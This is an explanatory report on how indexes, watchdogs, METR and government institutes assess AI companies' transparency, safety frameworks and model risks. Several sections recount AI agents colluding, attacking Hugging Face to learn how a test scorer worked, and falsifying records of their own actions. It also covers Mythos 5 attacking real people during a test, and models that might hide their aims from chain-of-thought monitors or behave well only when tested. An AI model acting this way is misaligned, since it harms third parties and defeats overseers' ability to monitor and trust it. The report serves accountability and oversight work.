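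The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents. Two researchers separately scored each of the 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4 percent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then reply with corrections and new disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into participating in the index.

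The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2025 score is not directly comparable with the 2024 score. The researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged, often to make the test harder, and they had changed the list of companies. Better evidence of a decline in transparency is that only half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. Some also stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

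For the six companies that sent no report, the team also had an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant material the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found for eight. Even experts with a list of what to look for overlooked a good deal of public information. The work also took a year. The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025 and finished in December, by which time Anthropic, for one, had released newer models.

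### Scoring the promises in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. On each criterion, a framework scores 0 percent if it does not mention the practice, 50 percent if it covers it moderately well and 100 percent if it is exemplary. A firm commitment to pause development scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing.

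Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, which helps explain the low scores. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision in any framework for every criterion. For example, if one company scored 75 and 10 percent on two equally important criteria and another scored 10 and 50, the peer ceiling would be the average of 75 and 50, or 62.5 percent. The actual ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median, and companies can hardly call the commitments behind it impractical when competitors have already made them.

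The scores measure only what companies have written, so a promise earns the same score whether or not the company keeps it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also score well for defining a danger threshold that is much too high.

SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the study. The researchers disclosed this, but SaferAI was not fully independent when it graded that framework.

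### Different grades for the same company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than written policy, with independent experts grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and governance. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten human survival. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic's overall grade was C+ and that three companies failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

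| Company | Wan and colleagues: transparency | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Middle group | 33% | C |
| Google | Middle group | 20% | C |
| Meta | Middle group | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| DeepSeek | Middle group | No framework to score | F |
| xAI | 14 out of 100, joint last | 16% | F |

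Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Meta's framework contained more explicit promises about modelling risks, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted things outside the frameworks, such as safety research. Both results can be right, but someone who sees only one may misjudge which company is more careful.

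### Changes that companies do not point out

Companies keep revising their frameworks, so a score can quickly go out of date. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. Zhu traced 710 commitments and looked for material changes, such as changes to who must act, what triggers the action or how binding the promise is. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

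Companies published an account of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The companies left 118 of these (30 percent) out of their accounts and mentioned another 134 only vaguely, for instance by saying that a type of commitment had changed without saying how. If vague mentions count as omissions, the total is 252 changes, or 64 percent. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account.

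Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the company had published an account of its changes, 70 percent of these were not mentioned in it under the stricter count, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened". Someone who read only the new framework would have no reason to suspect that the threshold had once contained a number. As with the annual reports in *Lazy Prices*, a reader has to compare the two versions to find the change.

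Anthropic's 34 percent is also out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu counted 86 material changes between the two versions, 56 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Anthropic is the only one of the companies to publish redlines, which are copies that mark every edit. It has published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

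Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did much of the coding and the checking, and no second person coded the changes independently. On whether a company had announced a change, two of the models agreed with the study's final codes less often than researchers normally require. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or vague, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent. Zhu also stresses that a silent change is not necessarily deliberate concealment, since the people who write these accounts may just describe the changes they care about. The study recommends that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction, which would make a watchdog's work much easier.

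### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI gave its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that rating, but the Midas Project found no sign that the company had put the safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

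OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this ability, although the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Whatever the right legal reading, OpenAI should have settled the meaning before it had a model to release, as the Midas Project argued. Otherwise, the company could narrow its promise whenever keeping it became inconvenient.

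The watchdog's second accusation, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that sorts models into risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to assign every new model a tier in each category but published none for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not cover loss of control.

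Neither accusation appears to have led to a public ruling. In February the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Later that year, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the office opened a formal investigation into the incident, which it describes in the statement *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the office sued OpenAI, as it announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

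The state brought the case under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53. But its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the Midas Project's argument. It also says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A careful reader could notice that OpenAI had not published a loss-of-control tier, but getting that number took an official investigation.

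### Whether anyone acts on a score

The best evidence that scores influence companies comes from the 2024 transparency index. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Wan and colleagues also report that the 2023 index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. These claims come from the index's own team, but anyone can check the new disclosures.

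The effect on companies weakened in 2025, when fewer took part. Five of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

There is less evidence that the safety grades have changed anything. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety in the previous edition. Seven months later, all three got an F. The 2026 reviewers also found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness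 Framework in August 2026 in response to the Hugging Face attack and to a model that was close to the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

Buyers could in principle use scores to choose between companies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how US local governments use FactSheets, in which sellers of AI systems answer 23 standard questions. From 19 interviews and 39 completed sheets, they found that sellers often treated the sheets as marketing. The answers had too little detail to serve as a risk assessment, though they helped start a conversation. These buyers might well benefit from an outside score, but the study did not test whether they would use one. The three companies at the top of the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses. That may mean business customers demand more information, which they could do without an index.

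The experts who produce these assessments sometimes go to work for AI companies. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025 and left the project. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and another now at OpenAI. They may have been fair, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether people are more lenient toward a possible future employer.

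A bad safety grade can protect bystanders only if it leads someone who can make the company change to do so. By contrast, the lower share price automatically protected the nurse who bought shares in the chemical company. So far, bad grades seem to have led companies and legislators to increase disclosure more than they have led anyone to reduce the danger.

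## METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Academic indexes and watchdogs work mostly from what AI companies publish, so they can easily miss a problem that a company leaves out. An evaluator may see more if the company gives it access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Since August 2025, its staff have read confidential documents at Anthropic, investigated a serious incident from inside OpenAI's offices, and spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They needed the companies' agreement for all of this, and the companies kept some control over what METR published.

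### A critique of Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might corrupt the data Anthropic will use to train later models. Anthropic examined nine such possibilities and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on its planned redactions.

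The public could read only the redacted report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also had the full text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, raw samples from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. Its reviewers could question Anthropic staff and had permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

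METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or correct. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test. Others concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Companies read this text to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model whenever it writes "I will cheat here", the model may learn to cheat without writing so, and the text becomes falsely reassuring. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

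This is a clear case of an evaluator improving a disclosure before the public saw it, much as underwriters sometimes find problems while a company drafts its prospectus. There were other cases. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the rest.

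The most important remaining disagreement was about what a lack of warning signs proves. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a model with dangerous aims would probably have revealed them at some point. METR replied that keeping quiet about an aim may not be a complex task. Training could make it a habit, as a person can avoid a subject without deciding to each time. The model might also recognise a test without writing that it had done so, and behave well only for that reason. METR thought this cast meaningful doubt on the behaviour tests, on which Anthropic relied heavily.

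METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was so limited in its abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. Reasons like these stop applying as models improve.

The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. METR judged that these details could plausibly help competitors and that publishing them would do little or nothing for safety. It asked for more disclosure in one place, where Anthropic had removed its reasons for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. The final report at least describes the kind of evidence METR saw. METR could also confirm that Anthropic had marked its cuts accurately because it had read both versions, a check that readers with only the redacted version cannot make.

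METR also had to trust Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind Opus 4, which it could not verify. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list, to check whether their accounts matched, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview adds only slight support.

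A critique like this starts from the company's argument and looks for weak steps. It can show that a conclusion does not follow, but it is a poor way to find a danger the company never considered, such as the contractor platforms missing from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In an independent assessment, the evaluator starts with a question about the world and collects its own evidence, which takes far more access and time.

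METR has continued to write critiques. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part of the August 2026 report that explains why Anthropic raised its misalignment estimate. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but cut nothing.

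### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined a hacking attack on Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done and why. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to produce *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with two of its own employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra.

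They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and in their second, they noted that the data were incomplete. Each time, OpenAI asked them back and supplied more data, and they spent six days on site in total. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning.

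OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover June 26 to July 13. METR answered seven agreed questions about that period, including questions about the order of events and the agents' reasons for joining in. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for running AI models. The credits cannot pay salaries, but few non-profits could easily have found that sum elsewhere.

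OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could broadly describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report contained over 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

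METR also acknowledged in a footnote that it had worried its report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". It stood by its substantive conclusions. The Wall Street analysts who covered Enron had a similar problem, since a company could stop taking calls from analysts who criticized it.

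METR deserves credit for telling readers this, but they cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher, or whether the difference was in the adjectives or in which findings came first. METR also had a public-spirited reason to be tactful, because a report that got evaluators shut out of the next investigation could leave everyone knowing less. An evaluator whose access did not depend on the company's goodwill would not have to weigh candor against future access.

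### What the public learned about the attack

OpenAI gave a talk about the attack at the Black Hat security conference and later published its own report, which drew partly on METR's work. Some of the facts would therefore have become public without METR. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims, so the two accounts are partly independent, although both depend on data OpenAI collected.

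METR's account is most useful for explaining the agents' motives. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents worked together to find a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still joined in. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. These details matter for judging whether such an attack could happen again, and someone who knew only that "an AI hacked a company" could not have guessed them.

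METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified material, all on a small scale. Companies use these records to monitor their agents, and evaluators use them to investigate incidents, so even small-scale tampering is a problem for both.

METR described the limits of its findings at length. Three people did not have time to read all the transcripts, which were extremely long and numbered over a thousand, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". The data also lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication. Because the investigation covered only two and a half weeks of activity, it could not have established how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents overall.

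Cotra (2026) explained the thinking behind the report in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity. She argued that most safety claims by AI companies are too vague for anyone to verify. For example, no agreed measurement could disprove a company's claim that its models are well aligned. She therefore thinks evaluators should put less effort into checking claims and more into producing evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Outside scientists would then have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard questions.

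Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluator's work. If METR had spent six days at OpenAI and published only a grade, nobody could have told a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra believes the Hugging Face report went a long way towards this ideal, although METR did not share its code or the prompts it gave its AI agents. She wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the findings would be "about as good as mine". But that reader is still an expert, and most people would need a journalist to explain the report. The journalist could at least consult other scientists who had examined the same evidence.

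METR's report reached the head of a rival company, who was in a position to act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to the report when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for thinking that companies should slow down the improvement of their models. He would have known about the attack without METR, but the report gave him a detailed account of the agents' behavior that was not written by a competitor.

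### The argument over who controls publication

In the same essay, from September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside staff with ongoing access similar to employees'. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor.

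Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies held to this position until at least October 5, after both had made their promises, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

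The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports until they know its models well. OpenAI denied wanting to sign off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

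An evaluator who works at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn could unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to the other. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once and having company staff observe them. The ban seems sensible, although it would leave fewer people able to compare companies. Observers are more worrying, since an employee might speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is in the room.

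There is also a safety argument for secrecy. If AI speeding up AI research is dangerous, as Amodei believes, then publishing exactly how Anthropic does it could increase the danger by helping others do the same. But this information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the secrecy is for safety or commercial reasons. A person with experience of earlier dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk.

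Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not share everything with the public because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. This is an almost pure form of the argument from expert intermediaries, and it is stronger here than for journalists or bloggers because Anthropic chose these experts for the task and gave them the means to do it.

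Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

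These reports are compatible because a company can control a publication in different ways. A veto lets it stop a report, and editorial control lets it change the evaluator's conclusions. A right of redaction allows neither, but it lets the company remove facts that readers would need to check those conclusions. METR had accepted a similar arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had no editorial control but approved which confidential evidence it could disclose. So Amodei's promise of findings "without editorial control" still allowed redaction, which a casual reader might not have realized.

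### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's largest assessment at Anthropic shows what a right of redaction can mean in practice. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

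METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a statistical margin of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

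METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant despite the uncertainty. He noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and that it had lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

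METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a paragraph about redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

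METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more harmful. Readers lose little by taking a competent evaluator's word for evidence that clearly points one way, but when experts who have seen everything are still unsure, other scientists might interpret the evidence differently, and here they couldn't see it. The assessment fell well short of the standard Cotra had set out six weeks earlier, through no obvious fault of METR's.

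On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's reviewers had read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which was worded differently from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, thought this was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied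 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was, even though nothing in it was plainly false. Careful reading could not have corrected this, and journalists, bloggers and academic indexes would all have repeated the same phrase. Only someone with both versions could point out the difference, which is a good reason to have evaluators inside these companies even when they cannot publish most of what they find.

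The press reported the main result within hours. In the summary of its story, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary left out the restriction to well-defined tasks and the wide margin of error, but it gave the public the most important point.

The table sets out the terms of four of these projects.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Company's control over the text | What the company removed |
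|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's sabotage report | Full report, internal documents, answers from staff | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Transcripts, messages, six days on site | Redaction of non-public information | Most raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, some figures |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
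| November 2026 | Acceleration of Anthropic's research | Internal data, about fifteen interviews, eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

The companies cut least where METR had the least new evidence to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic could have suppressed the whole review but cut nothing, whereas in November it removed most of the best material. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's openness from the number of redactions unless they also know what the evaluator saw. METR had done most of the November work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later assessments may contain more, but the right to redact is still the term most worth watching.

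### Proposals for stronger auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes that auditors use four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far the public should rely on them. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. METR's six days at OpenAI would presumably fall near the bottom of this scale. Publishing the level would help readers who know only that "independent experts" looked at a model, and not whether those experts read one report or spent a year at the company.

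A scale leaves open who picks the auditor and who pays. Reuters reported that experts were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's refusal of fees helps, but some evaluators accept them. Stan notes that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. The Next Web had reported in September that Anthropic was paying the firm and had acknowledged in the same announcement that this was not how things should work. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities also paid the credit rating agencies that rated those securities.

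Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 also pledged, in Anthropic's description, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge could bring evaluators into companies that have so far kept them out. But a company could still show its evaluator very little, or redact most of what the evaluator wrote.

Legislation could go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI, including one on testing and auditing and one on embedded evaluators. A legal right of access would remove the worry in METR's footnote, because a company could not respond to a harsh report by declining to invite the evaluator again. It would also make the arrangement more like bank supervision, which Amodei mentioned in September.

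A law of this kind would still need a rule for redactions. At present the company decides what is confidential, and the evaluator can only tell readers that something is missing. In the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic let METR judge the redactions in Anthropic's report and publish its verdict. A similar procedure could apply to redactions in an evaluator's report, with someone who has no stake in either organisation settling disputes. That person would sometimes side with the company, which would give readers a better reason than the company's word to believe the redactions were necessary.

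The current terms also permit METR to publish its conclusions but do not require it to warn anyone. METR has used this permission well, and it helped readers by mentioning the redactions in the opening paragraph of its November assessment. An agreement between a company and an evaluator to warn the public, like the one Wyeth could have made with the medical society, could also require the evaluator to state how much of the evidence the company had withheld. That requirement would cover evaluators with less of a reputation to protect.

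## Government institutes and regulators as readers

METR can tell an AI company that a safeguard is too weak, but it cannot make the company fix it. A government can, if the law gives it the power. Officials also answer, through ministers and legislators, to a public that includes the people at risk, and they can protect those people without informing them. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the UK's minister for AI reported that officials in two British pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments (Narayan, 2026). This makes anyone who depends on those departments a little safer, including people who have never heard of the programmes.

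### What the institutes test and publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and has more than 100 technical specialists. Companies give it their models, so it can run its own experiments instead of relying on system cards. It tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers and had tested over 30 by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

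The public learns only some of what the AI Security Institute finds. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, concluded that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains that the institute combined results from many models to show general trends. The combined results help readers see where the technology is going, but not whether a particular company's model is dangerous.

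The institute does sometimes publish critical findings about a named model. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The institute published these findings in October, even though the incident had happened in its own test.

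It is harder to find out which models the institute has not tested. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities. Under that policy, the government might not tell the public if a company stopped cooperating.

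The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It too tests models under voluntary agreements, and it has published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. CAISI cannot forbid a release, but the US government has powers that journalists and private evaluators lack. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had warned that people could get around the models' safeguards.

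### Anthropic and the British testers in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to AISI. Jones reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Kelly (2026) explains in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and that only approved partners can use it. Testing this version is particularly useful because a tester with only a heavily safeguarded model cannot easily tell what it would do for someone who got past the safeguards.

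Anthropic gave a partial explanation in its announcement, saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad as quickly as possible. It did not say whether the government had told it to leave AISI out.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on September 24, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

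The request makes it likely that Anthropic was following the government's wishes, so it would be unfair to treat the episode simply as a company avoiding scrutiny. But the official's account doesn't explain why AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American officials had already finished with Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

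In Britain, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on September 9. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safe. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also includes the Cabinet Office's response, which said AISI was working closely with Anthropic and had just tested Astra. The government was therefore willing to name a tested model when this helped its case, despite what Narayan had told Parliament in January. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future.

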